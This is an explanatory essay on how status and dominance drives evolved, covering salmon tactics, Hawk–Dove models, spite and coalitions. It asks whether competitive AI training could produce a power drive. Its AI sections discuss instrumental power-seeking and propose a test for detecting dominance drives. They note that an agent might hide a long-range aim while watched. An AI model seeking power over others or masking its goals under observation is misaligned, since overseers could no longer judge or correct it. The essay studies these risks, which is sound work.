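# Status and dominance drives: their evolution in social groups, and whether competitive training could produce them in AI

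## The question and its basic terms

Status and dominance drives are dispositions to seek rank, deference or control over other people as ends in themselves. In evolutionary accounts, these drives arose from competition within social groups, because individuals who won rank and allies tended to leave more descendants, who inherited the desire for both.

That history is also the basis of a common reassurance about artificial intelligence, that machines won't want power because, unlike people, they have no ancestors who competed for it. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador have defended versions of this argument. But developers do train some AI systems by making them compete. OpenAI Five, for example, learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing against copies of itself. If competition gave people a desire for rank, it might do something similar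 to a trained system, or it might only make the system good at a game. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some terms from biology and machine learning.

### When success depends on what the others do

Frequency-dependent selection is natural selection in which a trait's success depends on how common it and competing traits are in the population. Readiness to fight is an example, because its benefit to an animal depends on how many others are also ready to fight. Thick fur, by contrast, helps an animal in a cold climate whether or not its neighbours have it.

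Pacific salmon are a standard example. Young, Cluney and Weir (2020), in *Fisheries‐induced evolution of alternative male life history tactics in Coho salmon*, describe two types of male coho salmon on the Oregon coast. Most males mature at three years old, after 18 months at sea. These large "hooknose" males typically fight for access to spawning females. The other males, called "jacks", return a year younger and much smaller, after only six months at sea, and usually fertilise eggs by sneaking in beside a spawning pair. *The evolution of personality disorders* (Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro, 2023) explains why neither type should take over. Sneakers breed without having to fight, so their numbers grow while they are rare, but once they are common they get in each other's way and their numbers fall.

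The biologist Mart Gross first described this system as a mixed evolutionarily stable strategy. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. In the mixed version, the population is stable at the proportion of jacks to hooknoses where both types reproduce equally well over a lifetime.

Berejikian, Van Doornik and colleagues (2010), in *Mating success of alternative male phenotypes and evidence for frequency-dependent selection*, tested the idea on Chinook salmon. They stocked eight breeding groups with six females and 16 males each, and varied the number of jacks among the 16 from four to ten. Large males had more access to females and left more offspring when they were the rarer type, and jacks showed the same tendency more weakly. If the total number of males had also varied, crowding could have produced the same pattern. The evidence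 is weaker than eight groups would suggest, because the offspring counts come from only four of them, and in another group a single large male fatally injured all four jacks before most of the observed spawning happened.

Evidence from wild fish fits the theory less well. King, Tallmon and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive success of jack and full-size males*, took genetic samples from nearly every coho that returned to one Alaskan creek over a decade. Jacks left 0.7 returning offspring on average and full-size males 1.1. The two could still have equal lifetime success, because the count leaves out males that died at sea, and jacks spend less time there. But across seven brood years the team found no evidence that the gap varied with how common jacks were. This counts somewhat against the theory, though seven years is a small sample. DeFilippo, Schindler and colleagues (2018), in *Recruitment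 variation disrupts the stability of alternative life histories*, describe years in which jacks were more than half of the spawning males in an Alaskan population of sockeye salmon. They attribute this to jacks from a large year-class often breeding among older males from a smaller one, and to fishing, which reduces the number of older males further. Frequency dependence can therefore exist without producing the stable balance that textbooks describe.

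It also need not leave the population better off. Svensson and Connallon (2018), in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, give a simple model with two types, A and B, where *p* is A's share of the population. A's fitness falls as A spreads, while B's stays constant:

- fitness of A: *W*<sub>A</sub> = *V* − *ap*
- fitness of B: *W*<sub>B</sub> = *V*(1 − *s*)
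- rate of change of A's share: *p*(1 − *p*)(*W*<sub>A</sub> − *W*<sub>B</sub>)

With the illustrative values *V* = 10, *a* = 4 and *s* = 0.2, B always scores 8 and A scores 10 − 4*p*. Average fitness is about 8 when A is rare and rises to 8.25 when A makes up a quarter of the population. At that point A still scores 9 against B's 8, so A keeps spreading until it makes up half the population. Both types then score 8, and competition has cancelled the whole gain in average fitness. Selection carries A past the share that maximizes average fitness because A's share responds only to the difference between the two types' fitnesses.

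Contests over rank also depend on what others do, and the best-known model of them is the Hawk–Dove game. The prize in these contests need not be a mate, and the broader term "social selection" covers selection through success in competition with members of one's own species for any resource, including mates.

### Status, dominance and prestige

Status is a position in a group that brings deference or better access to resources. Dominance and prestige are two ways of gaining it.

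Dominance is rank based on threat or force, and it shows when one party regularly yields to another. Its study began with Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, who started recording which hens pecked which when he was ten and in 1922 published the "pecking order" he had found. Strauss, Curley and colleagues (2022), in *The centennial of the pecking order*, report that researchers have since settled on defining dominance as a pattern of repeated contests between two individuals in which one consistently wins and the other yields by default instead of escalating. Dominance in this sense describes a relationship between two individuals, so a hen may dominate one neighbour and yield to another. An observer can establish it by recording who yields, without knowing what either bird wants.

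This last point causes confusion because "dominance" also names a personality trait. When Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro write about dominance in people, they include a sense of superiority and a striving for power. But holding a dominant position and striving for one don't always go together. For example, other animals may all make way for a large, placid one. The two could be even more separate in AI systems, since a program might reliably make others yield without any striving.

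Prestige is rank that others grant freely to someone whose skill or knowledge they value. A good hunter whose advice everyone seeks has prestige, while a man whose neighbours hand over meat because they fear him has dominance. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* restates Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White's explanation that people defer to the skilled in exchange for the chance to learn from them. Henrich and Gil-White thought prestige was unique to humans because humans rely so heavily on learning from each other. Tracy and Witkower (2026), in *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, treat dominance and prestige as distinct, largely independent and effective routes to high rank, though they acknowledge work that disputes this view.

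### Training by competition

In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, and a program scores how well it did with a number called the reward, such as one for winning a game and zero for losing. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it observes. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Training usually adjusts these values by gradient descent, which calculates what small change to each value would reduce a measure of error (or, in reinforcement learning, make high-reward behaviour more likely), makes that change, and repeats the process many times.

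Reward, in this arrangement, is an input to the training process. The agent need not represent it, let alone want it.

Self-play means training an agent against current or earlier copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the wider practice of using rewards to train several agents in a shared environment. In population-based training, developers train many agents in parallel and periodically replace the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones. This method is the closest of the three to natural selection because it involves copying, variation and unequal survival. All three can reproduce the salmon's situation, in which the value of a behaviour depends on what everyone else is doing. For example, an opening move that beats the current opponent may lose to a later copy that has learned to counter it.

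In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two crews fishing the same lake compete for today's catch, but both lose if they catch all the fish.

Relative payoff is what a player earns compared with its rivals, rather than its total earnings. In a two-player zero-sum game, the distinction does not affect how one should play. In a mixed-motive game it can matter a great deal, because a player who earns 8 while its rival earns 10 has a higher total but a lower relative payoff than one who earns 5 while its rival earns 3. Natural selection works on relative payoff, as the model of types A and B shows, and so does population-based training at the step where stronger agents replace weaker ones. Gradient descent on an agent's own total reward does not directly favor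 a higher relative payoff, although holding rivals back may still increase that reward in some games. The term "competitive training" therefore covers methods that could encourage rather different behavior.

### Strategy, means or end

If an agent bullies its rivals after competitive training, the behaviour may be a learned strategy, which earns reward in the training game but is not evidence of how the agent will act in other settings. It may be instrumental power-seeking, the pursuit of power because power helps to reach some other goal. Or it may come from a drive, a disposition to pursue something for its own sake that persists even where the pursuit no longer brings reward.

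The contrast between means and end follows Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), which separates AI systems that have power as an instrumental goal from those that have it as a final goal. Ngo adds that AI systems might gain power without aiming at it, for instance because people hand it to them. This possibility differs from the learned strategy because it concerns how AI systems might come to have power, whereas a learned strategy may involve grabbing power energetically inside one game without gaining any elsewhere.

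Ngo notes that most of the debate has concerned power as a means. The central argument is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that things like resources and self-preservation are useful for a wide range of final goals, so agents with very different aims would have reason to pursue them. Ngo points out that the argument depends on strong assumptions about the agent. The agent's goals must be large enough in scale for extra power to help, and it must follow the reasoning through even when that leads to extreme outcomes.

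On Ngo's account, an agent could want power as a final goal, and so have a drive for it, while lacking much of the planning ability and long-range concern that Bostrom's instrumental argument requires. If a system is too short-sighted to scheme for power, Bostrom's argument does not apply to it, but the system could still have the drive.

Ngo also distinguishes what a selection process favours in an agent from what the agent itself wants. Insects sustain elaborate hierarchies through evolved instincts, without understanding them. He thinks OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, can probably likewise be very good at winning without understanding what winning is. On that reading, their aggression in the game is a learned strategy, although Ngo allows that competitive training might leave some agents with a lasting goal of outcompeting each other.

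A drive can outlast its original benefit, as the human craving for fat and carbohydrates did when food became plentiful. Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro observe that this craving once led people to seek game and fruit and now leads them to fast food.

### The persistence test

Cravings that evolved under scarcity persisted after the scarcity ended. This suggests testing whether a trained agent's behaviour persists in a new setting, and whether it persists where it is no longer rewarded.

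In a simple hypothetical game, four agents gather apples that regrow slowly. An agent can charge at a neighbour, losing time in which it could have picked half an apple. The neighbours have learned that a collision follows if they stay put, so they leave, and the charging agent gains three apples. After enough rounds of training, one agent charges constantly. Its developers then stop adjusting its policy but leave it a memory of recent rounds, so it can still keep track of what happens.

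First they move the agent to a different map with unfamiliar rivals and berries in place of apples, where intimidation would still work. If the charging disappears, it was probably a learned strategy tied to the old game. If it continues, something has carried over, but they can't tell what, because the agent would have reason to charge on this map whether it treats power as a means or as an end.

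Next they make the fruit so abundant that nobody can pick it all. An agent now loses half an apple each time it charges a rival, and gains nothing. An agent that threatened rivals only to get fruit should stop once it has had time to notice this, while one with a dominance drive should keep charging.

This second step could mislead, because the agent may keep charging only because its training never prepared it to respond to abundance. That would be rigidity, a much less interesting finding than a drive. So the developers might also disable charging and provide a gate that shuts rivals out, where using the gate carries a small penalty and gains no fruit. If the agent started using the gate, a habit of charging would not explain it, but a desire to make others give way would.

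Jack Chinook salmon sneak when larger males are present, but Berejikian and colleagues note that they court females openly when there are none. Their sneaking therefore depends on the setting and isn't something they are disposed to do for its own sake.

"No longer pays" also needs care, because a disposition can do badly on one occasion and still benefit the agent on average. The developers in the example would therefore have to watch many rounds. It is harder to judge whether power-seeking is instrumental, because that depends on whether it serves the agent's own goals, which the developers may not know. An agent with a distant aim might accept losses now to secure obedience later, and while it was being watched it would look exactly like an agent with a drive. The test is therefore better at exposing a narrow learned strategy than at separating power as a means from power as an end. The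 same difficulty arises with people. Ngo remarks that evolution gave humans a drive towards power itself, which makes it hard to tell how much of their pursuit of influence comes from reasoning about its uses.

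## Mathematical models of contests, rank and coalitions

Models of animal contests began as an attempt to explain restraint. In many snake species, males wrestle each other without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks hold off when a rival turns and exposes its unprotected side. This restraint needed explaining because the winner of a fight gains mates, territory or rank, so natural selection might be expected to favour fighting to the death. The accepted explanation was that unrestrained fighting would harm the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) doubted that selection between groups could produce restraint on its own, and asked whether it might benefit the individual animal.

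In "The Logic of Animal Conflict" (1973), John Maynard Smith and George Price simulated contests in which two animals took turns making a harmless move, attacking or retreating. Each attack had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. An animal gained 60 points for winning, lost 100 for a serious injury, and gained up to 20 for coming out of a short contest without one. A "hawk" always attacked, a "mouse" never attacked and fled if attacked, and a "retaliator" made harmless moves until its opponent attacked, then struck back.

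In a population of hawks, a hawk averaged −19.5 points per contest and a mouse 19.5, because the mouse left early and unhurt. Mice could therefore invade a population of hawks. Retaliators could resist invasion because no other strategy did better against them, although mice did equally well. The result depends on animals losing little by retreating. If an animal loses as much by backing down as by being seriously injured, Maynard Smith and Price note, hawk becomes the best strategy. This would apply to a species whose males get only one fight in a lifetime for the chance to breed.

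### Hawks and doves

In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) reduced the problem to two strategies, in what is now the standard Hawk–Dove game. A hawk escalates until it wins or is injured, while a dove displays and retreats if its opponent escalates. Winning the prize adds *V* to a contestant's expected number of offspring, and an injury subtracts *C*. If two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning or being injured, and if two doves meet, each has an even chance of getting the prize.

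| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk earns | (*V* − *C*)/2 | *V* |
| A dove earns | 0 | *V*/2 |

If hawks make up a share *p* of the population and animals meet at random, the average earnings are:

- hawk: *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*
- dove: (1 − *p*)*V*/2

The mix of hawks and doves stops changing when both earn the same amount. The hawk's earnings minus the dove's are (*V* − *pC*)/2, which is zero when *p* = *V*/*C*. If the value of the prize, *V*, is greater than the harm of an injury, *C*, the difference is positive at every value of *p*, and hawks take over completely.

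With *V* = 4 and *C* = 10, the stable share of hawks is 40%. At that share, a hawk loses an average of 3 against other hawks and gains 4 against doves, for an overall average of 1.2 per contest. A dove gets nothing against hawks and an average of 2 against other doves, so it also averages 1.2. If hawks fell to 20% of the population, they would average 2.6 to the doves' 1.6 and become more common again. At 60%, they would lose an average of 0.2 while doves gained 0.8, so hawks would become less common. In a population of only doves, each would average 2, but the first hawk to appear would gain 4. This is another case of the effect Svensson and Connallon describe, in which frequency-dependent selection lowers a population's average fitness.

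Maynard Smith and Parker point out that the 40% could mean either that four animals in ten always escalate or that every animal escalates in 40% of its contests. They also show that, in the second case, no other probability of escalating can spread. Every strategy earns the same 1.2 against a population that escalates 40% of the time, so a newcomer's success depends on how it does against its own kind. In those contests, a newcomer that escalates with probability *q* earns *C*(0.4 − *q*)²/2 less than the 40% strategy earns against it, a shortfall of 1.8 for a pure hawk (*q* = 1).

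The two populations would show the same amount of fighting, but only the first contains animals with a fixed aggressive temperament. A stable level of aggression in a population is therefore weak evidence about any one animal's disposition.

The *V*/*C* result also depends on which strategies the game allows. If animals can respond to what their opponent does, retaliation can be stable instead, as in the 1973 simulation. Maynard Smith and Parker report a later finding by Gale and Eaves that the same richer game has a second stable outcome, a mixture of hawks and "bullies", which escalate but back down if the opponent fights back. Which outcome evolves depends on how the species' ancestors behaved.

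### Conventions about who yields

Real opponents are rarely in identical positions, and a visible difference between them can replace the mixture of hawks and doves with a convention. Suppose that in every contest one animal found the food first and the other came later, and that the order of arrival affects neither the value of the food nor who would win a fight. Suppose also that every animal follows the rule "escalate if you were first, give way if you were second".

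No animal gets hurt in this population. An animal earns 4 as the finder and 0 as the latecomer, so it averages 2 if it is in each position half the time, compared with 1.2 in the mixed population. An animal that breaks the rule does worse. A latecomer that escalates meets a finder that is ready to fight, and averages −3 instead of 0. A finder that only displays gets the food half the time, and averages 2 instead of 4.

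The opposite rule, that finders give way to latecomers, is just as stable. The convention works because everyone expects it, and neither party has to be stronger or hungrier.

When a difference between two animals matters to the contest, for example because one is larger or has more to lose, Maynard Smith and Parker find that two conventions may still be stable. In the "common-sense" convention, the animal with more to gain or more fighting ability persists, and in the "paradoxical" one it gives way. In their analysis of a contest of persistence between an intruder and an owner with more to lose, a population that starts out ignoring the difference moves to the common-sense convention. Fights still break out when the animals have imperfect information about which role each of them has.

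A pecking order may work in a similar way. The visible difference could be who won the last fight between the two animals, or even how one of them fared against another animal. Johnstone (2001), in *Eavesdropping and animal conflict*, extended the Hawk–Dove game to include bystanders that watch contests and adjust their behaviour towards the contestants, and found that selection favours some eavesdropping when losing an escalated fight is harmful enough. When bystanders are watching, a victory can be worth more than the prize, because it may also make later opponents give way. An animal might then benefit from fighting over something worthless. This would be a strategy for obtaining food and mates later, though to an observer it would look like a love of winning.

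### Competition for rank has no fixed optimum

Hawk–Dove treats the prize as given. In papers published in 1979 and 1983, the biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard developed a broader account, social selection, of how competition within a species changes it over time. According to *Can Neglected Tropical Diseases Compromise Human Wellbeing*, she extended Darwin's reasoning about rivalry for mates to rivalry for food, nesting sites and other resources. *Sexual selection is a form of social selection* argues that this broader process explains ornaments and weapons that would otherwise seem to harm survival. *Social competition and selection in males and females* lists competition for social rank, fighting, competitive display and suppressing a rival's reproduction among the forms of rivalry common in both sexes.

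A trait that helps an animal outrank others remains an advantage even after every animal has more of it, because rank is relative. A group of ten has one top position however strong its members are, so an animal that would have led its grandparents' generation may come fifth in its own. Selection therefore keeps strengthening the trait until its drawbacks outweigh the benefit of higher rank. Fur thickness, by contrast, has a best value in a stable climate, and selection stops changing it once a species has reached that value.

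A second game in the 1973 paper shows this. Two animals that cannot injure each other compete by waiting. Both lose fitness as time passes, and the prize goes to whichever holds out longer. If everyone waits for the same time, an animal that waits slightly longer wins every contest. Once the loss from waiting exceeds the value of the prize, *V*, leaving immediately is better than staying. No single waiting time is therefore stable, and the population settles into a spread in which short waits are common and long ones rare, with the probability of waiting until the loss reaches *x* proportional to *e*<sup>−*x*/*V*</sup>. In that spread, every waiting time brings the same average gain. Leaving immediately gains nothing, so the average animal also gains nothing, because the two rivals' combined losses equal, on average, the value of the prize.

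Boulton, Walling and colleagues (2017), in *Phenotypic and genetic integration of personality and growth under competition*, studied the genetics of dominance and growth in 384 captive-bred swordtail fish. Dominant males grew faster and survived better, and dominance was weakly but measurably heritable. If selection spreads the genes for dominance, each fish inherits more competitive ability but also faces more competitive rivals, which cancels some of the gain in growth. Boulton and colleagues inferred this from genetic correlations rather than observing it over generations, and the inference assumes that dominance causes faster growth.

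Aggression can stop rising even without a fixed optimum. *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* (Moore, McGlothlin and Wolf, 2021) models three traits in males that fight over mates: body size, a signal such as antlers or a colour patch, and aggression, which each male adjusts by comparing its rival's signal with its own. The average level of aggression, *A*, changes in each generation in proportion to *b* − *cA*, where *b* is the benefit of winning and *c* is the harm from escalated fights. Fights become more damaging as rivals become more aggressive, so average aggression stops changing when it reaches *b*/*c*.

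Signals and body size can escalate together. A large signal makes rivals less aggressive, which helps more when rivals are big enough to do serious damage. If large signals go with large bodies, selection for the signal also makes the average male bigger and more dangerous, which strengthens selection for the signal. For both traits to escalate, this feedback must outweigh the ordinary disadvantages of carrying the signal. Moore and colleagues found that the signal must also be honest, meaning that it correlates with body size.

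If their model is right, an endless contest for rank is more likely to exaggerate the means of intimidation than the readiness to fight. But this steady escalation isn't guaranteed. Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) note that when one player's advantage is another's loss, adaptation and counter-adaptation may cycle without ever reaching an equilibrium.

### Small populations and relative payoff

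The standard definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy assumes an infinitely large population, in which harming one rival makes no difference to the average payoff. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, found that stable behaviour in a finite population is "spiteful", meaning that individuals act to lower their competitors' payoffs as well as to raise their own. This tendency is stronger in smaller populations.

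For example, suppose three animals each earn 10, and one of them starts giving up 1 to make a randomly chosen rival lose 3. It now earns 9, while its two rivals earn 10 and 7, an average of 8.5. The spiteful animal is worse off than before but ahead of its rivals' average, so its share of the next generation grows.

Spite is also stable once all three practise it. Each then ends up with 6, after losing 1 by attacking and an average of 3 from being attacked. If one animal stops attacking, it saves the 1 and ends up with 7. But each of the other two now faces only one attacker, which picks it half the time, so each ends up with 7.5. The peaceful animal does better than before but worse than the other two, so selection maintains spite and keeps all three at 6, although each would have 10 if none attacked.

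The advantage disappears quickly as the population grows. With *N* animals, the rival's loss of 3 lowers the average of the others by 3/(*N* − 1), which exceeds the actor's own loss of 1 only if *N* is less than 4. With four animals the act leaves the actor's relative standing unchanged, and with five it lowers it. In a population of 30, an animal that loses 1 by harming a single rival gains relative standing only if the rival loses more than 29.

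The population here is everyone whose descendants compete for the same places, which may be many more individuals than an animal meets. If the young of a band of 30 breed with neighbouring bands, the relevant number is larger than 30, and spite that seriously harms the actor's own reproduction becomes harder to explain. Schaffer's result is therefore a doubtful explanation for a general human taste for harming rivals. It applies better where a few competitors replace one another.

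Less extreme competition follows the same logic. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize of 4, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined effort. If both try to earn as much as possible, each spends 1 and earns 1 on average. If one spends 2, its own earnings fall to about 0.67, but its rival's fall to 0.33. In a population of two, selection therefore favours the bigger spender until both spend 2 and earn nothing on average. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* finds an effect in the same direction when players must also pay to enter a contest. Finite-population selection makes them enter more often, and try harder, than they would if they were maximising their own earnings.

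### Coalitions

Models of contests between two animals leave out allies, who can matter more to rank than strength does. In *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008) simulated a group whose members differ widely in fighting ability, with scores drawn at random between 0 and 10. Each member also has an "affinity" for every other member, which starts at zero and can become positive or negative.

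Conflicts break out between random pairs. In the default version, each bystander has a 50% chance of noticing a conflict, and one that notices may join a side. The chance of helping someone is 5% when affinity is zero and approaches certainty as affinity grows. A side's strength is the average ability of its members multiplied by the square of their number, and its chance of winning is its share of the two sides' combined strength. An animal of ability 4 fighting alone against one of ability 9 wins about 31% of the time. With a partner of the same ability, its side has a strength of 4 × 2² = 16 against 9 and wins 64% of the time.

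The outcome changes how the participants treat one another later. Winners on the same side gain one point of affinity for each other, losers on the same side gain half a point, and opponents lose half a point. All affinities fade steadily towards zero. Gavrilets and colleagues compare this updating to reinforcement learning. The animals do not estimate who will win or what they stand to gain.

In the model, an alliance is a network of members who are all unusually likely to help one another. Alliances can appear suddenly when a group becomes slightly larger, its members become slightly more likely to notice conflicts, or affinity fades slightly more slowly. Any one of these changes can turn a group with no alliances into one with an alliance whose members always support each other. The likely reason is feedback. Two animals that win together help each other more, which leads to more joint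 victories, but this cycle starts only if they win together again before the affinity from their last victory has faded.

Members of the same alliance have similar success whatever their individual strength, but different alliances can fare very differently, so the group as a whole can remain unequal. Gavrilets and colleagues added births and deaths to the model and let newcomers inherit the friendships and enmities of a parent or of someone they imitate. When this inheritance is weak, a few alliances coexist. When it is faithful, the largest alliance grows, because its members win more conflicts and so have more offspring or attract more imitators, who join the same alliance. Within several generations it can include the whole group, and everyone then has similar success despite large differences in strength.

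The equality may not last. In some runs the all-inclusive alliance broke up soon after it formed, because its members now had only one another to fight. It had been fairly stable while at least one outsider remained, since victories over an outsider strengthen every tie within the alliance. Gavrilets and colleagues' analysis suggests that equality can persist only if the average of the four changes in affinity is positive. With the default values the average is 0.125. If losing together lowered allies' affinity for each other by half a point, the average would be −0.125 and equality would collapse.

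Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that the model may explain how human ancestors moved from ape-like hierarchies to the egalitarian bands of many foragers. In their account, better memory and social awareness carried groups past the threshold. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that apes and humans fall on opposite sides of it. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* adds that the model does not explicitly connect affinities to language or to other factors that researchers think important in this transition.

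The model leaves a larger gap on the question of drives, because it holds the animals' readiness to start and join fights constant, so selection cannot change it. The model explains how alliances and equality could arise among animals that already start and join fights, but not how competition could give them a desire for allies.

### Why selection might produce a motive

The other models also leave out motives. Maynard Smith and Parker define a strategy as a specification of what an individual will do in every situation it may face. An animal that escalates against latecomers could be acting from reflex, hunger or a love of winning, and its payoffs would be the same. To explain a motive, a model has to show that having it affects reproduction.

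In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a model in which selection acts on preferences instead of directly on behaviour. Players choose whatever they like best, given what they expect the other player to do, but the number of offspring they leave depends on their material earnings. A preference that differs from material self-interest can still spread if it changes how other players act.

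Suppose that in a Hawk–Dove game with *V* = 4 and *C* = 10, most players care only about their material earnings, but a few "proud" ones hate yielding so much that they always escalate. If an ordinary player can see that its opponent is proud, its best choice is to give way and earn 0, since fighting would earn −3. A rare proud player therefore earns 4 from almost every contest, while ordinary players earn 1.2 from each other. Pride spreads until about 48% of the population is proud. At that point, proud players meet each other often enough that both types earn the same amount, only 0.62.

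A proud player does well because its opponents know that it won't back down. An ordinary player could threaten to fight to the end, but its opponent would know that it had reason to give way instead of carrying out the threat. If opponents couldn't tell proud players from ordinary ones, a rare proud player would face opponents who escalated 40% of the time, and would earn 1.2, the same as everyone else.

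The argument requires preferences to be visible, but visible signs can be faked, a problem Maynard Smith and Price recognized in 1973. In their simulation, the best response to a reckless fighter was to leave at once, so they reasoned that animals would gain by faking uncontrollable rage and that rivals would then learn to discount it. A sign that is impossible to fake would avoid this problem, and they suggested musth, a periodic condition in male elephants, as a possible example. During musth, glands on the elephant's head release a dark fluid that runs down his face. Other elephants avoid him, and he may gain rank that outlasts the condition.

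Visibility can also work against pride. In a 2007 analysis, the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya allowed any preference to appear. When players could see each other's preferences perfectly, only efficient outcomes could be stable, which in this game means that everyone displays and earns 2. The population that is 48% proud falls far short of that, so some other preference can invade it. One example is a player that displays when it meets its own kind but otherwise acts like an ordinary player. It earns 0.62 while it is rare and more once it starts meeting others like itself. When preferences were completely hidden, stable behaviour had to match what players who cared only about material earnings would choose. A taste for winning can thus survive when rivals can see it and the alternative preferences are limited, which is a much weaker claim than that competition generally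 produces one.

A drive for status could also evolve by another route, but only in small populations, where selection favours being ahead of one's rivals. A player that simply wanted to be ahead would tend to do what selection favours without calculating how many descendants it would leave. In *Evolutionary determinants of war*, Konrad and Morath (2013) applied Schaffer's definition of evolutionary stability to small sets of players, such as neighbouring countries, that can either accept a peaceful division of resources or fight. The evolutionarily stable preferences led players to reject some peaceful divisions that ordinary self-interested players would have accepted.

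A third possibility is that an inherited motive replaces detailed rules for behaviour. An animal that competes for food, mates and nesting sites against rivals that change from year to year would need a great many such rules. If rank helps in most of these contests, it might be simpler to inherit a liking for rank and learn how to get it. The biologist Olof Leimar has explored this idea in a model of evolving learners. This explanation leads most directly to a drive in the full sense, because the liking would apply in situations that the animal's ancestors never met.

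The economists' models do not establish that step. They give each player a preference that is fixed for life and study how well it does in a particular game. Within that game, a proud player is equivalent to one with an unbreakable habit of escalating, provided rivals can recognise the habit as well as they recognise pride. Telling the two apart would require changing the game, as when a gate replaced charging in the apple-gathering example.

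## Evidence from humans and other animals

The models show how selection could have favoured a desire for status, but they don't show that it did. If it did, people nearly everywhere should care about their standing, and people with high standing should have left more children under conditions like those of the past. Both predictions are reasonably well supported when "status" means respect, but the evidence that people everywhere want to dominate others is much weaker.

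### The desire for respect

Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed research from psychology, economics, public health and several other fields. They call a motive fundamental if satisfying it affects long-term wellbeing and health, if it drives a wide range of behaviour, if it does not derive from another motive, and if it appears across cultures, sexes, ages and personalities. They conclude that the desire for status meets all four criteria.

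The review defines status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference, which is prestige. It excludes studies of dominance, and states that few if any scholars think humans have a fundamental need to gain influence through fear. It also excludes power, meaning control over resources and punishments. Psychologists mostly treat the desire for power as varying between people, some of whom actively avoid having it. Ngo's remark that evolution gave humans a drive towards power itself therefore goes beyond what the review shows.

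Some of the wellbeing evidence comes from Anderson's earlier work on friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods. On average, people one standard deviation higher in status scored 0.45 standard deviations higher in wellbeing. This may be because happy people win more respect, so the team also ran an experiment in which participants imagined meeting someone with either very high or very low standing. Participants who felt higher in status as a result then reported greater wellbeing. That suggests a causal effect, but a brief exercise can't show that the effect lasts, as the first criterion requires.

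The widest study in the review, by Louis Tay and Ed Diener, covered more than 60,000 people in 123 countries. In every region, people who felt respected tended to have higher wellbeing. But participants were asked whether they felt treated with respect and were proud of something, and everyone in a village could answer yes to both. The study is therefore better evidence for a universal desire for respect than for a desire to rank above others.

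People also react strongly when their standing is at risk. A meta-analysis of 208 studies, which Anderson and colleagues cite, compared stressful tasks in which others could judge the participants with tasks in which they couldn't. The tasks with possible judgement raised the stress hormone cortisol more than three times as much. Most of them tested competence in public, such as by having people do mental arithmetic in front of an audience, so Anderson and colleagues think participants feared losing status more than being disliked.

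The evidence on rank itself is more mixed. In one laboratory study, 88% of participants wanted the first or second position in their group. When researchers asked about real groups, such as workplaces and sports teams, only 55% wanted to be at or near the top. Anderson and colleagues explain the rest by citing experiments in which people chose a lower rank because they believed the group expected it. This may be right, but it makes the claim that people want high rank harder to refute, since seeking high rank and declining it would both be consistent with wanting it.

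### Rank and reproduction

The desire for status could be universal without having evolved. As Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, high status brings so many rewards today that people might learn to want it. An evolutionary explanation also needs evidence that status increased reproduction.

Von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, combined 288 statistical associations from 46 studies. They chose nonindustrial societies to limit the effects of contraception and modern medicine. The studies measured men's status by physical formidability, hunting ability, wealth or political influence, and their reproductive success by outcomes such as wives, births and surviving children. The overall correlation between status and reproductive success was 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.31. This accounts for less than 4% of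 the variation in reproductive success between men, but an advantage this small could still matter over many generations if the traits behind it were heritable.

For comparison, they analysed 53 results on dominance rank and mating success in other male primates, and obtained 0.80. Their abstract presents this as an ordinary correlation, but the main text gives it as Fisher's *Z*, a different scale on which 0.80 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66. The human figure is almost the same on both scales, so the gap between men and other male primates is smaller after conversion but still large. It is also large if the human figure is restricted to mating success, where the effect was about 0.20 in societies that allow men several wives and 0.13 in monogamous ones.

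Von Rueden and Jaeggi also tested whether status mattered less among foragers, who tend to be more egalitarian than farmers and herders. It didn't.

| Main way of getting food | Effect of status (Fisher's *Z*) | 95% interval | Associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.32 | 64 |
| Small-scale gardening | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 | 108 |
| Agriculture | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.34 | 101 |
| Herding | 0.29 | 0.10 to 0.44 | 15 |

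The intervals are wide enough to allow a moderate difference, and foraging is only a rough proxy for equality. Some foragers on the west coast of North America had chiefs, and in some Australian groups older men held power and had many wives. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that status became worth having only with farming and herding.

It is weaker evidence about motives, because height, hunting skill and wealth can give a man status whether or not he seeks it. To show selection for the desire for status, researchers would need to find that men who wanted status more also got more of it and had more children as a result. Von Rueden and Jaeggi claim only that their findings are consistent with an evolved basis for status-seeking.

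Their data also leave out women's status. In *Dominance rank and female reproductive success*, Shivani and colleagues combined 444 effect sizes from 187 studies of 86 mammal species. They found that high rank consistently benefited females, but warn that publication bias may have inflated the effect.

### Prestige and dominance as separate routes

Henrich and Gil-White (2001) argue in *The evolution of prestige* that people defer to the skilled because of the benefits of copying them. Selection first favoured people who could identify and copy the most successful individuals. Copying works better at close range and over a long time, so learners also evolved a tendency to flatter the people they wanted to learn from.

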